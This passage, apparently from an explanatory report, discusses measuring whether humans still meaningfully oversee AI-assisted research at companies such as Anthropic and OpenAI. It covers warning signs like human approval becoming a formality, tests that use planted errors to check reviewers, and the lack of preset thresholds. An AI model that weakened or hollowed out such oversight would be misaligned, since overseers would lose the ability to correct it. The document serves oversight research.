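| AI makes more high-stakes decisions | People may no longer choose the direction of research. | Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track this. |
| Changing the human verdict does not change what happens next | Human approval has become a formality. | The companies' reported measures do not test this directly. |

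No single measure is enough. A falling intervention rate is reassuring if reviewers still catch planted errors, but worrying if they miss more of them. Likewise, a team may explain a system's design well and still overlook a subtle flaw. Companies would learn more by tracking these measures together over time.

Companies also have to decide in advance what to do if the results get worse. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish information about how much AI contributes to their research, but according to *Comprehension Audits*, neither has proposed a level at which these measures would trigger limits.
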